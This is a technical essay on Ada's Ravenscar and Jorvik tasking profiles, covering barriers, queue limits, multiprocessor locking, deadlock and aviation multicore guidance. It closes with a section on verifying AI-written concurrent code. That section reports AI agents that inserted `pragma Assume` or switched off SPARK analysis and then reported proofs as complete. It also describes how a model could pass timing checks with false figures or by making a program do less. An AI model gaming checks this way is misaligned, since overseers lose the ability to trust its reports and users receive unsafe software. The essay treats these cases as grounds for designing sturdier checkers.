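Jorvik drops six of Ravenscar's 26 restrictions and replaces a seventh with a weaker one. *TTF-Ravenscar* (Burns, Wellings and Malik, 2013) noted that critics often found Ravenscar unable to express common real-time patterns, and that Ada's standardisation body had refused to extend it, partly for fear of "feature creep". Jorvik adds features as a separate profile, leaving Ravenscar unchanged.

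| | Ravenscar | Jorvik |
|---|---|---|
| Callers waiting on one entry | One | No limit |
| Entries in one protected object | One | No limit |
| Barriers | A constant expression or a stored Boolean | Longer expressions, within the limits of `Pure_Barriers` |
| Relative delays | Forbidden | Allowed |
| `Ada.Calendar` | Forbidden | Allowed |
| `Ada.Synchronous_Barriers` | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Implicit heap allocation | Forbidden | Allowed |

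Jorvik does not limit entry queues at all. Any limit has to come from the programmer.

Jorvik leaves the rest of Ravenscar unchanged, including the bans on `select` and on creating tasks while the program runs. The original `Train` program and the cab device `Vigilance` would therefore fail to compile under Jorvik too. A programmer who needs a wait with a time limit still has to build one.

### The smaller relaxations

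AdaCore describes the last four changes in the table mostly as conveniences. A Ravenscar programmer could already get the effect of a relative delay with `delay until Clock + Interval`, and `Ada.Calendar` is useful for adding the date and time to log messages.

Allowing relative delays removes a safeguard. AdaCore still expect programmers to use `delay until` for periodic tasks, but the compiler no longer requires it. Even the compliant example in AdaCore's *Use the Jorvik Profile (CON02)* is a task that repeatedly prints a message and then executes `delay 1.0`, so each cycle takes longer than a second. AdaCore's *Use the Ravenscar Profile (CON01)* gives almost the same loop as an example of an error. A project can restore the safeguard by adding `pragma Restrictions (No_Relative_Delay);` to its Jorvik program.

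GNAT's version of Jorvik is stricter than the standard about heap allocation. AdaCore added two restrictions against allocating tasks and protected objects on the heap without a `new` in the source code. For example, GNAT rejects a protected object containing a string whose length comes from a function call, which standard Jorvik permits. The compiler can't determine the object's size in advance, so it would otherwise put the whole object on the heap.

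### What a barrier may contain

Under `Pure_Barriers`, a barrier can compare and combine only constants, simple components of the protected object, and the number of callers waiting on one of the object's entries. For an entry called `Put`, this number is written `Put'Count`. The Annotated Ada Reference Manual also allows membership tests and conditional expressions built from the same parts.

These examples follow from the definitions in the manual. `Capacity` is a constant.

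| Barrier | Ravenscar | Jorvik | Reason for the Jorvik result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Not_Empty` | Yes | Yes | A stored Boolean |
| `not Empty` | No | Yes | A logical operator on a stored Boolean |
| `Count < Capacity` | No | Yes | A comparison |
| `Put'Count = 3` | No | Yes | A comparison with the number of callers |
| `Count + 1 < Capacity` | No | No | The addition could overflow |
| `Count < Capacity - 1` | No | Yes | The compiler can do the subtraction |
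| `Flags (Next)` | No | No | `Next` could be outside the array |
| `not Is_Full` | No | No | `Is_Full` is an ordinary function |

The last line costs some readability, as AdaCore admit, since `not Is_Full` is clearer than a comparison of two numbers.

As with Ravenscar's simpler barriers, these limits exist because Ada does not specify how many times a barrier is evaluated, so side effects could make a program behave differently under another compiler. An extra evaluation could also raise an exception that would otherwise never occur, and the run-time system would need code to handle it. A recursive function could use an unpredictable amount of time and stack at each evaluation.

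With all three excluded, a barrier has the same value however often the system evaluates it, as long as the object's data and queues stay the same. AdaCore's conclusion that the number of evaluations won't matter therefore holds for the program's results. Each evaluation still takes time, though, so an engineer analysing timing needs to know how the particular run-time system evaluates barriers.

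### The buffer with two entries

With these rules, the buffer for the train's radio reports needs no suspension objects:

```ada
Capacity : constant := 4;
type Report_Array is array (1 .. Capacity) of Report;

protected Buffer with Priority => 20 is
   entry Put (Item : in Report);
   entry Get (Item : out Report);
private
   Store    : Report_Array;
   Count    : Natural  := 0;
   First    : Positive := 1;   --  where the oldest report is
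   Slot     : Positive := 1;   --  where the next report goes
end Buffer;

protected body Buffer is
   entry Put (Item : in Report) when Count < Capacity is
   begin
      Count := Count + 1;
      Store (Slot) := Item;
      Slot  := Slot mod Capacity + 1;
   end Put;

   entry Get (Item : out Report) when Count > 0 is
   begin
      Count := Count - 1;
      Item  := Store (First);
      First := First mod Capacity + 1;
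   end Get;
end Buffer;
```

This is AdaCore's example with small changes. The barriers read `Count` directly, so no separate flag can go out of date, as one did in the faulty Ravenscar buffer. The buffer also works with any number of producers and consumers, though it still suits only producers for which waiting is acceptable.

### How long a caller waits

Now return to the radio, which one task can hold at a time. Suppose the program has three fixed reporters and the `Emergency` task, and each message takes 0.2 seconds to send. The programmer can state the longest queue in the declaration:

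```ada
protected Radio is
   entry Seize with Max_Entry_Queue_Length => 3;
   procedure Release;
private
   Free : Boolean := True;
end Radio;
```

With four tasks, one can hold the radio while the other three wait, so the limit of three is never exceeded. In the worst case `Emergency` joins the queue last:

| Order of the queue | Ahead of `Emergency` | Longest wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival (the default) | The holder and two reporters | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
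| Priority | The holder | 0.2 |

If calls are served in order of arrival, the alarm misses its half-second deadline even though the queue has a limit. Jorvik does not set a queuing policy, so the programmer can choose `Priority_Queuing` if the run-time system supports it. Neither figure includes time when other tasks interrupt the holder, or any second blocking of `Emergency` after it wakes.

According to the Ada Rapporteur Group's *Entry Queuing Policies*, a call that would take the queue past its limit fails with `Program_Error`. If someone added a fourth reporter and all four called before the alarm did, one would hold the radio, three would wait, and the alarm's call would fail. Priority queuing would not help, because the call fails before it can join the queue. SPARK catches this earlier by allowing no more tasks to call an entry than the entry's queue limit.

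The aspect defaults to −1, which means no limit. Even then, a queue cannot grow without bound, because the set of tasks is fixed and a task can wait in only one queue at a time. But in a program with 20 tasks, an engineer without better information would have to assume 19 callers.

GNAT first implemented this feature as `Max_Queue_Length`, a name some of its documentation still uses. Under the tests in GCC's *[Ada] Implement pragma Max_Entry_Queue_Length* (2019), a limit is valid on a single entry but not on a whole protected type, although the standard allows both.

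### How much work an open barrier can trigger

Queues also affect tasks that never wait in them. The epilogue of a protected call keeps running entry bodies until no open entry has a waiting caller, whereas under Ravenscar it runs at most one entry body.

Rogers and colleagues use an approach they call "last task in". The task already inside the object runs the entry bodies for all the waiting tasks. Their version of a synchronous barrier is a good example. With new names and a group of three tasks, it looks like this:

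```ada
protected body Meeting is
   entry Arrive when Leaving or Arrive'Count = 3 is
   begin
      Leaving := Arrive'Count > 0;
   end Arrive;
end Meeting;
```

Tasks A, B and C pass through it in these steps:

| Event | Callers waiting afterwards | `Leaving` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A calls `Arrive` | 1 | False |
| B calls `Arrive` | 2 | False |
| C calls `Arrive`, and the barrier opens | 3 | False |
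| C runs the body for A | 2 | True |
| C runs the body for B | 1 | True |
| C runs the body for itself | 0 | False |

C releases every waiting task before it leaves the protected object, so no task can pass through twice, as one could in the barrier that Burns and Wellings built from suspension objects.

If each run of the body, with its barrier tests, takes 0.2 ms, C's call takes at least 0.6 ms, while A and B do almost no work. Any of the three might arrive last, so the engineer has to add 0.6 ms to the execution time of each. C also runs at the object's ceiling priority throughout, so it could block a more urgent task for 0.6 ms, whereas a single entry body would block that task for 0.2 ms.

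More generally, suppose an operation takes *c* by itself, and the object's entries have queue limits *q*₁, *q*₂, … and bodies that take *c*₁, *c*₂, …, including barrier tests. The time inside the object is then at most

*c* + *q*₁*c*₁ + *q*₂*c*₂ + …

The engineer uses this figure as *C*(*L*, *P*) in the blocking formula for ceiling locking. Rogers and colleagues give essentially the same rule and conclude that schedulability can still be analysed because the programmer controls the limits.

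The rule can be much too cautious. Suppose `Buffer` has three producers and one consumer, with queue limits of three and one, and each entry body takes 0.1 ms. For a call to `Get`, the formula gives 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 ms. But if the buffer is full and all three producers are waiting, `Get` makes room for only one item. One `Put` runs, the buffer is full again and the barrier closes, so the call takes 0.2 ms. An engineer can use the lower figure, but has to justify it from the barriers and entry bodies as well as the queue limits.

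### Measured costs

In 2017, Rogers and colleagues measured how much slower Ravenscar programs ran on a run-time library that supported the new profile than on one that did not. They ran the same programs on both libraries, using a suite from AdaCore's *ESA Ravenscar Benchmark*, which helps developers of space software assess the overhead of Ada's features.

| Operation | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Entry call when the barrier is open | 54% |
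| Entry call when the barrier is closed | 25% |
| Protected procedure call when the object has a closed entry | 13% |
| Reading an entry's `'Count` from a procedure of the same object | 21% |
| Reading `'Caller` in an entry body | 58% |

The last operation, which identifies the calling task, takes longer because a different task may be running the body. Protected objects without entries are no slower, since the library has a separate routine for them.

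Rogers and colleagues warn that going from two instructions to three would count as a 50% increase, and they judged the overhead acceptable. If an open entry call took 10 microseconds under Ravenscar, the extra 5.4 microseconds would use about 0.05% of the processor for a task that makes one such call every 10 ms. Long queues are likely to matter more, but Ravenscar programs cannot have them, so these benchmarks did not measure their effect.

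The comparison also leaves out the main reason to use Jorvik. A programmer who needs a two-entry buffer would write different code under each profile, and the Ravenscar version might be slower because of its extra calls and retries. The profile's developers made these measurements themselves, and there seem to be no later ones. AdaCore's 2021 introduction to Jorvik still cites the 2017 paper for execution-time overhead.

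### Which programs each profile is for

AdaCore recommends Ravenscar for software that needs certification or formal verification, and for programs that need the smallest and fastest code possible. It intends Jorvik for hard real-time and embedded programs without those requirements. The argument is that a run-time system with loops and queues takes more work to examine than one without them, and that certification requires this examination but calculating deadlines does not.

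The measurements support the claim about speed. AdaCore's argument about certification is plausible, but neither their introduction nor *Predefined Profiles* gives the size of the larger run-time system or the extra cost of certifying it. A fair comparison would also include the application, because a certified Ravenscar program may contain a handwritten workaround that someone has to examine too.

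The distinction between the two profiles is also less sharp in practice. SPARK can analyse programs under either profile, so choosing Jorvik does not rule out formal verification of the application. AdaCore's two coding guidelines mark both profiles as relevant to safety and list the same goals for each. The guidelines call for using one profile or the other but do not explain how to choose between them.

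In 2017 AdaCore supplied Ravenscar with the small run-time system meant for certification and the new profile with the full one, so a team that needed the small system had to use Ravenscar. Other teams can start with Ravenscar and change one line if they later need Jorvik, since every Ravenscar program also obeys Jorvik's rules. They would have to redo the timing analysis with figures for the new run-time system. Moving from Jorvik to Ravenscar could mean rewriting every protected object that has more than one entry or lets more than one task queue.

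## Ravenscar programs on several processors

The train's computer has so far had one processor. Ruiz writes in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada* that single-core chips are becoming scarce, so safety-critical systems increasingly have to run on chips with several processors, or cores. Ravenscar and Jorvik fix each task to one processor, which lets an engineer analyse each processor's tasks separately. The separation is incomplete because tasks on different processors still share data and hardware.

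### One processor for each task

The programmer chooses the processor with the aspect `CPU`:

```ada
task Brake   with Priority => 25, CPU => 1;
task Reader  with Priority => 20, CPU => 1;
task Display with Priority => 5,  CPU => 2;
task Logger  with Priority => 2,  CPU => 2;
```

Each processor should have its own ready queue, according to the Ada Reference Manual. If `Brake` is running, `Reader` has to wait even if processor 2 is idle. If the programmer never sets `CPU`, every task runs on the same processor. If a task's `CPU` value is higher than the number of processors on the board, the task fails and never runs.

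Full Ada also lets tasks move between processors, which can use spare capacity better. For example, three tasks that each need 60% of a processor don't fit on two processors if each task must stay on one, although together they need only 180% of the available 200%. Fixed assignment can waste this capacity, but it lets the engineer keep the response-time recurrence and count only the higher-priority tasks on the same processor. `Brake` no longer interrupts `Display`, because they run on different processors.

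A task can still wake a task on another processor. Suppose processor 1 handles the door alarm and `Door_Response` runs on processor 2. In GNAT's run-time system, as Ruiz describes it, processor 1 sends processor 2 an interrupt, and processor 2 updates its own ready queue. The engineer has to allow for this extra step and for any variation in when it happens.

Ada 2012 was the first edition of the language to define how Ravenscar behaves on several processors, and a later correction banned `CPU` values computed at run time. The 2005 ISO guide predated both, and ISO/IEC updated it in 2025 to add the rule that tasks are assigned to processors statically. The updated guide also mentions leaving out some language facilities to keep the run-time library simple.

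The Ada Reference Manual warns that on more than one processor, "many guarantees of single CPU scheduling no longer apply". For example, priorities alone no longer guarantee mutual exclusion.

### Why protected objects need a lock

On one processor, the journal's ceiling of 25 keeps `Brake` from running while `Logger` is using it. With the tasks on different processors, `Logger`'s priority has no effect on processor 1, so `Brake` can run and call the journal while `Logger` is halfway through changing it.

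The run-time system therefore needs a real lock for the journal and for `Speed`, which `Reader` and `Display` share. It doesn't need one for the driver's settings, because only `Display` and `Logger` use them and both run on processor 2. Since Ada 2022, the programmer can state this by giving the settings object the aspect `CPU => 2`. A call from a task on another processor then raises `Program_Error`, according to the Annotated Ada Reference Manual's *Multiprocessor Implementation*.

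A task waiting for a lock usually spins, keeping its processor and testing the lock repeatedly. Burns and Wellings, in *Locking Policies for Multiprocessor Ada*, cite considerable evidence that spinning is better than suspending unless protected operations are very long. A task that suspended itself could also be blocked again when it woke.

Ada lets a task spin at the object's ceiling priority, but Burns and Wellings point out that the wait has no useful bound unless the tasks also queue. GNAT's locks give each arrival a numbered ticket and serve the tickets in order. At most one task per processor can be in the queue, because a task spinning at the ceiling keeps the object's other users on its processor from running. If tasks on *m* processors use an object and its longest operation takes *a*, a caller waits at most

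(*m* − 1)*a*,

and the whole call takes at most *ma*. With four processors and a 2 ms operation, a caller could wait 6 ms and then need 2 ms for its own work.

On a single processor, a lower-priority task can block `Brake` only once per activation, but here `Brake` may have to wait at every call. If it writes to the journal three times and `Logger` gets there first each time, `Brake` spends 6 ms waiting. The engineer has to add this to the execution time of `Brake`. The wait also delays `Reader`, because `Brake` occupies processor 1 while it spins.

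### When the task holding the lock loses its processor

The bound assumes that the task holding the lock keeps running. Suppose `Reader` is inside `Speed`, whose ceiling is 20, and `Display` is spinning on the other processor. `Brake` then becomes ready, preempts `Reader`, as the ceiling rule allows, and runs for 5 ms. `Display` spins for all 5 ms, although `Reader` needed only 0.1 ms to finish.

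Ruiz gives the same (*m* − 1)*a* bound for GNAT's locks but doesn't discuss this case. An engineer who relies on the bound should check that no task can preempt a lock holder, or add the preempting task's running time to it.

The simplest remedy is to forbid preemption inside protected objects, for example by giving every object a ceiling priority above every task's. `Display` then waits at most 0.1 ms. However, `Reader` might spin for 0.3 ms while `Display` is inside `Speed`, then spend 0.1 ms inside it, so it could delay `Brake` by 0.4 ms even though `Brake` never uses `Speed`. Burns and Wellings consider this the best protocol if every task still meets its deadline.

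For other programs they propose MrsP, the Multiprocessor resource sharing Protocol, in which a waiting task gives its processor time to the task that is holding it up:

1. `Reader` enters `Speed` on processor 1, and `Display` starts spinning on processor 2.
2. `Brake` preempts `Reader`.
3. The run-time system moves `Reader` to processor 2 and gives it a priority one above that of the spinning `Display`.
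4. `Reader` finishes its operation and returns to processor 1. `Display` enters `Speed`.

This restores the bound, apart from the time spent moving tasks, without delaying `Brake`. Burns and Wellings, in *A Schedulability Compatible Multiprocessor Resource Sharing Protocol*, tested a prototype on a four-core Linux computer, where each move typically took about 8 microseconds. Moving `Reader` there and back would take about 16 microseconds, which is worthwhile if the alternative is a 5 ms wait. The moved task may also run more slowly at first, because its data is not in the new processor's cache. A second design avoids moving tasks by having the waiting task carry out the other task's operation, but this works only if the operation has no side effects outside the protected object.

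The original protocol also gives each object a separate ceiling on each processor. The journal's ceiling on processor 2 would be 2, because `Logger` is its only user there, so `Display` could interrupt `Logger` at any time. For Ada, Burns and Wellings suggested keeping a single ceiling for each object, which is closer to the existing language but makes `Display` wait for `Logger`.

They hoped that the next edition of Ada would include MrsP if a trial implementation went well. The Ada 2022 definitions of Ravenscar and Jorvik still specify only `Ceiling_Locking`, and the GNAT run-time system that Ruiz describes never moves a task between processors.

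### How nested calls deadlock

Ceiling locking on one processor also prevented deadlock when `Logger` called the fault table from inside the journal and `Brake` called the journal from inside the fault table. On two processors, the same program can deadlock:

| Step | `Brake` on processor 1 | `Logger` on processor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters the fault table | Enters the journal |
| 2 | Calls the journal and spins | Calls the fault table and spins |

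Both tasks spin forever at priority 25. The ceilings are correct, and `Detect_Blocking` doesn't treat a call to another object's protected procedure as a wait, so the run-time system raises no exception. `Reader` and `Display` stop as well, because the spinning tasks occupy both processors. Forbidding preemption wouldn't prevent the deadlock, and neither would tickets, since each task is already next in line for the lock it needs.

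Programs with nested calls can still deadlock unless the programmer follows a further rule, so Ruiz's claim that the static model prevents "deadlocks by construction" is too strong.

One such rule is to number the objects and let a task enter an object only if it has a higher number than every object the task is already inside. If the journal is 1 and the fault table is 2, `Logger` can stay as it is, but `Brake` has to enter the journal first. Tasks cannot end up waiting for each other in a circle, because at least one would have to hold a higher-numbered object while waiting for a lower-numbered one. Burns and Wellings suggest raising an exception when a task breaks the order.

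Alternatively, a project can ban nested calls. `Brake` would copy what it needs from the fault table, release the table's lock, and then write to the journal. No task would hold one lock while waiting for another, and each call would keep the simple bound of *ma*. However, the fault table might change between the two calls, so the programmer must make sure `Brake` can safely use an old copy.

A third option is to put both objects under one lock. This shortens the waits for some tasks but not for others. Suppose four tasks run on four processors. Two call the journal, which calls the fault table, and the other two call the fault table directly. Each object needs 1 ms for its own work.

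| Locks | Longest journal call (ms) | Longest direct call to the fault table (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, in a fixed order | 8 | 3 |
| One for both objects | 6 | 6 |

With separate locks, a journal call may have to wait for the other journal call. Each takes 1 ms in the journal and up to 3 ms to get through the queue for the fault table, so the two together can take up to 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 ms. With a single lock, all four tasks join one queue, where two journal calls of 2 ms and two direct calls of 1 ms take 6 ms in total.

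The example and the method are from Burns and Wellings. Their formula would give 4 ms for a journal call under the single lock, because it leaves out the work that journal calls do in the fault table. Their conclusion that neither arrangement is always better still holds. Zhao, Garrido and colleagues (2020) later completed the schedulability test for MrsP with nested calls.

If a project can put all the users of both objects on one processor, it needs none of these rules, because the original single-processor proof then applies.

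### Interference through the hardware

Tasks on different processors can delay one another even if they share no data, because the processors on a chip often share a cache and a path to memory. When `Display` redraws the screen on processor 2, it may push `Reader`'s data out of the shared cache or keep the memory busy when `Reader` needs it. The scheduler cannot control this, as *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* points out.

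This undermines the separate analysis of each processor. The recurrence for processor 1 doesn't include `Display`, but the execution times in it now depend on what `Display` does. A time measured while processor 2 was idle may be too low.

The US Federal Aviation Administration warns in *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) that software may take "much longer to execute" on a multicore chip than when it runs alone. The document gives no typical figure, and a figure from one chip would be a poor guide to another because the delay depends on the hardware and on the other software running.

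### What aviation authorities ask for

The FAA's guidance covers chips with at least two active cores that run software at the three most demanding of aviation's five assurance levels. Applicants must identify every interference channel and show that their countermeasures work. An interference channel is any property of the chip or its software through which one task could affect another. Applicants must also show that the software's combined demands on memory and other shared hardware never exceed what the chip can supply.

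Applicants may determine a program's worst-case execution time separately only after showing that interference is under control. Otherwise they have to determine it by analysis and confirm it by tests on the real chip, with all the software running in its final configuration. At the lowest of the three levels, applicants may skip the interference analysis if the safety case doesn't require strict separation between programs, but if they skip it they have to test all the software together.

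The FAA also asks for a way to detect and contain failures of the chip, which may include a "safety net" that doesn't depend on the chip. For the train, the safety net could be a separate circuit that applies the brakes if the computer stops responding.

The guidance isn't legally binding. EASA's *Use of multi-core processors* (2022), the European counterpart, also lets applicants propose another method if they show it is equally safe.

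Ravenscar fits one of the FAA's main assumptions, that software stays on its assigned core after start-up. MrsP fits less well because it moves tasks, so an applicant would have to show that these moves are limited and predictable.

The run-time system can also reduce interference. In the version that Ruiz of AdaCore describes, each processor has its own queue of delayed tasks and, if the hardware provides one, its own timer. The multicore code differs from the certified single-core code in only 15 conditional constructs, so AdaCore can reuse much of the evidence from the earlier certification. But Ruiz leaves interference from shared caches and memory traffic to the application's designer, who has to analyse it even if the program follows every Ravenscar rule.

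### Scheduling by earliest deadline

Assigning each task to a fixed processor can leave some of each processor's capacity unused, and fixed priorities can add to the waste. GCC offers a non-standard profile, `GNAT_Ravenscar_EDF`, that keeps Ravenscar's restrictions but always runs the ready task with the earliest deadline. Burns had proposed such a profile in Ada Letters (2013).

If tasks share no data and their deadlines equal their periods, this policy meets every deadline on a processor as long as total utilisation is at most 1, ignoring overheads. In the earlier example with `Fast`, `Middle` and `Slow`, `Slow` missed its deadline under fixed priorities when its execution time was raised from 5 to 6 units. Utilisation was only 0.98, so all three tasks would meet their deadlines under the earliest-deadline policy.

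The drawback is that an overrun can make almost any task late. `Brake` would lose the protection of its high priority, because a less important task with an earlier deadline would run first.

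## AI-written concurrent code under Ravenscar-style rules

The checks that Ravenscar makes possible work equally well on code written by people and code written by language models, which are AI systems that can write programs from a description in ordinary language. A team could therefore reject any AI-written concurrent code that fails these checks. How much this would help depends on which mistakes models make and which of those the checks can find.

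### How well models write concurrent code

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, gave 23 models 115 concurrency problems to solve in Java. They adapted 43 problems from a textbook and used variations of these for the rest. A model checker, Java PathFinder, then searched the possible orders of events in each program, within limits on time and depth. A program passed only if it compiled and the checker found no fault. These are four of the results, with the last four columns counting errors in first attempts:

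| Model | Passed at first attempt | Passed at least once in three attempts | Compilation errors | Deadlocks | Races | Unhandled exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 105 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 | 91 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 85 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 57 | 71 | 41 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Stronger models have since replaced all four, so pass rates today are probably higher. Some of the deadlocks might also be harmless in an embedded program. In the example that Huang and colleagues print, a Java program can't end because two worker threads are waiting for work that never comes, but a Ravenscar task is supposed to wait like this.

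A program could also pass the checker and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues examined 115 of the programs that passed and found faults in 9. Four used the wrong variables, and in two the threads never interacted. Other programs failed because they ran everything in a single thread. Of 23 such programs, 19 contained code designed for several threads but never started those threads.

Concurrency faults also occur in larger AI-written systems. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a bug-finding system whose developers generated more than 90% of the code with AI help. One of its services froze after a few hours because several threads were deadlocked, waiting for locks. The developers don't say whether a model wrote the faulty lines. They found debugging harder because they didn't know the code well.

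There is much less evidence about timing. In *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, Abtahi and Azim (2025) had GPT-4 write sensor and networking tasks for FreeRTOS, a small real-time operating system. They logged missed deadlines in their tests but don't report how many. They give a worst-case execution time of 12.8 ms for GPT-4's original code and 8.6 ms after specialised AI agents helped revise it. These figures are only the longest times observed, and the code ran on an emulator, which cannot fully reproduce the timing of a real device.

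Benchmarks for embedded software mostly leave out concurrency. In *RealEmbedBench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 15 of 125 online posts about developers' problems concerned scheduling and task management, but they built their benchmark around the three more common topics. The test suite in *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) does not yet include programs that depend heavily on interrupts.

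### Repair and review with help from tools

Models do much better when another tool identifies the relevant code. *DR.FIX* (2025) describes a system that combines program analysis with a language model to repair data races. At Uber, the system fixed 193 races in 18 months, and developers accepted 86% of its repairs.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Interrupt-Aware Static Detection of Deadlocks in Rust Operating Systems*, measured how much such help matters when a model reviews code. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find deadlocks in four operating systems written in Rust. Searching the source code unaided, the model reported 5 deadlocks, of which 2 were real. They then gave it 132 possible deadlocks from a static analyser, of which 26 were real, and it marked 29 as likely, including 25 of the real ones. This took about $12 in model fees, compared with $41 for the unaided search. Neither method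 shows how many deadlocks remain undiscovered.

Many of the analyser's reports involved interrupts. In one system, a shell command changes the keyboard settings while holding a lock. If someone presses a key then, the interrupt handler tries to take the same lock and waits forever, because the command cannot continue until the handler finishes. Rust's safety rules don't prevent this deadlock. Under Ravenscar's ceiling rule, the processor would delay the interrupt until the command had finished changing the settings.

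*CIR+CVN* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested an approach closer to Ravenscar. An AI model writes a concurrent design in a restricted notation, in which every lock and shared variable has a unique global name. A tool checks the design against 61 rules, and a model checker then searches every state the design can reach. If either finds a fault, the AI model gets a report that identifies the statements involved.

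Zhang and Liu gave five models the same five faulty designs to repair. GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Opus repaired all of them, usually in one round. DeepSeek-V3 failed on the most complicated one. The designs were tiny, with at most three threads and 218 reachable states. The results apply only to the designs, not to programs later written from them.

Ravenscar offers some of the same advantages in ordinary source code. Its protected objects are declared at library level, so if calls name them directly, a tool can determine which tasks share which data without tracing pointers.

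### A checking sequence

Tools exist for each of the following steps, at least for simple processors, though a team would have to connect them:

1. **Compile the program under the profile.** The compiler rejects the banned constructs.
2. **Run SPARK's checks.** GNATprove looks for data races and other tasking errors.
3. **Bound the execution times.** A static analyser calculates the longest time for each task and protected operation on the actual processor. The checker rejects the program if a loop has no limit or the analyser marks a bound as unsound.
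4. **Calculate the response times.** A tool confirms that every task follows an approved template, takes priorities and protected calls from the source code, and compares each response time with the deadline.
5. **Accept or reject the program.** After a rejection, the model gets the error message and submits a new version, which goes back to step 1.

After each repair, the program has to go through every step again, because the repair can cause a new problem. GPT-4 fixed races in Abtahi and Azim's firmware by adding locks. The equivalent repair in a Ravenscar program adds a protected object, which may increase another task's blocking time.

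An AI model that writes code must not control the settings of the tool that checks it. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents, models that can edit files and run tools by themselves, write security software in Ada and SPARK. He used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. GNATprove proved all 49,280 statements it had to check in a collection of about 78,000 lines, nearly all written by agents.

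Early in the project, an agent that could not complete some proofs inserted `pragma Assume`, which tells GNATprove to accept a statement without proof, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, an agent used `SPARK_Mode => Off` to exclude code in many places from the analysis. He did not ban that setting completely because some code, such as network connections, needs it.

A stricter checker could confine such code to packages that only people can edit. Everywhere else, it could reject both constructs and any other way to silence a warning or call code in another language.

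### Inputs the model must not supply

A model can safely propose anything that a tool will verify. For example, it can choose priorities and ceilings because later steps would reject unsuitable ones. It can also suggest a loop limit if GNATprove proves that the loop never exceeds it. The following inputs have to come from elsewhere:

| Input | Trusted source | What a false value could hide |
|---|---|---|
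| Deadlines and required periods | The system's requirements | A task that runs too rarely or finishes too late |
| Minimum gaps between events | Hardware specifications, or a gap that the code enforces | Extra interruptions |
| Execution times | Analysis of the compiled program | Work that doesn't fit |
| Run-time system overheads | The vendor or independent measurements | Time spent switching tasks |
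| Required tasks and outputs | The system's requirements | Missing functions |

A model that supplies its own timing figures can make any response-time calculation pass. In the earlier example, `Slow` had an execution time of 6 units and missed its 20-unit deadline by one. If the model reported an execution time of 5, the calculated response time would be 20 and the program would pass. If it gave the correct execution time but stated that `Middle` ran at most every 24 units instead of every 12, the calculated response time of `Slow` would be 18. In both cases the arithmetic would be correct, but `Slow` would still miss its deadline when the program ran.

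A model may do this without intending to deceive, by guessing a figure that the request left out. If the source code enforces a minimum gap with `delay until`, the checker can read the gap from the code instead of trusting an estimate. If events arrive faster than that, the program may respond late or lose some of them, but the extra events cannot make the other tasks late.

### Which errors the sequence catches

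| Error | Step that catches it |
|---|---|
| Creating tasks or using a rendezvous | Compilation |
| Data race on an ordinary variable | SPARK |
| Ceiling too low, or a wait inside a protected operation | SPARK |
| Exception that could end a task | SPARK |
| Deadlock between nested protected calls on one processor | SPARK, because correct ceilings prevent it |
| The same deadlock on several processors | None, unless the checker also enforces a lock order |
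| Loop with no limit | Execution-time analysis |
| Too much work to meet a deadline | Response-time calculation |
| Two tasks waiting for each other's signals | None |
| Protected data that changes between two calls | None |
| Missing task, or all the work done in one task | None, unless the checker compares the program with a list of required tasks |
| False event rate from a source the team trusted | None |
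| Wrong behaviour within the deadline | None |

Adding a model checker would catch tasks that wait for each other. It could also find some of the faults in separate protected calls if someone stated what should always be true of the data.

The last row describes the most serious gap. Philipp's agents wrote a secure-connection program that put two values in the wrong order when calculating an encryption key. GNATprove proved every statement it checked, because none of them specified the order. The error appeared only when the program tried to communicate with an independent implementation. Similarly, a brake controller that released the brakes when it should apply them would pass all the timing checks if it met its deadlines.

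### Would the restrictions help or hinder a model?

The strongest argument for Ravenscar is that a checker can reject code mechanically, without another model judging whether it looks safe. The checker's messages often identify a particular line, and Zhang and Liu's results suggest that models can use such messages well. Philipp's project shows that the method can work with Ada on a larger scale, although he reports no use of tasks. For one encryption program, he estimates that the agents needed about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one.

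Models' training data probably contains far less Ada than Java or Python. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested four models on languages with different amounts of available code, though not on Ada. In less common languages such as Lua and Haskell, models sometimes did about as well as in Java and Python. In Gleam and MoonBit, which have almost no public code, the best model solved only 1% of the harder problems. Ada has decades of published code, so it is probably closer to Lua than to Gleam, but there is much less Ravenscar code.

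Feedback can make up for some of this. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, used a model to annotate existing Ada programs for GNATprove, and succeeded on 50.7% of their benchmark. A year later, Philipp's agents wrote both the programs and the annotations, using an instruction file about SPARK that they updated after each project.

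In the online discussion *Best LLMs for ADA (SPARK)*, one user recalled that Gemini had needed 25 attempts and about four hours to produce a working SPARK program in December 2025, but said it had since become much better.

Restrictions also encourage workarounds, and a model may write a bad one. The faulty buffer in the 2017 guide has been public for years, so models may have learned it as an official example. If the model also added a default value to suppress GNATprove's message, the program would pass every step and still lose reports.

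A model could also satisfy the checker by making the program do less. If it removes every signal between tasks, for instance, no signal can be lost. Zhang and Liu guarded against this by checking that each repaired design could still reach its intended result. Two of the 24 successful repairs initially failed this check, and the models corrected both after one more round of feedback. A Ravenscar checker would need a similar check, such as a test that every report placed in the buffer eventually reaches the radio.

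Jorvik may therefore be a better starting point than Ravenscar for AI-written programs that don't need the smallest run-time system. Jorvik allows a buffer to have two entries, so that workaround is unnecessary, and a tool would do the longer blocking calculation.

### Similar rules in Java and Rust

Teams that use other languages have similar options. In *Ravenscar-Java*, Kwon, Wellings and King judged Java too complex for confident use in high-integrity systems, even with its real-time extensions. Java programs can load new classes at run time and often select which version of an operation to call only then. Both features make analysis difficult.

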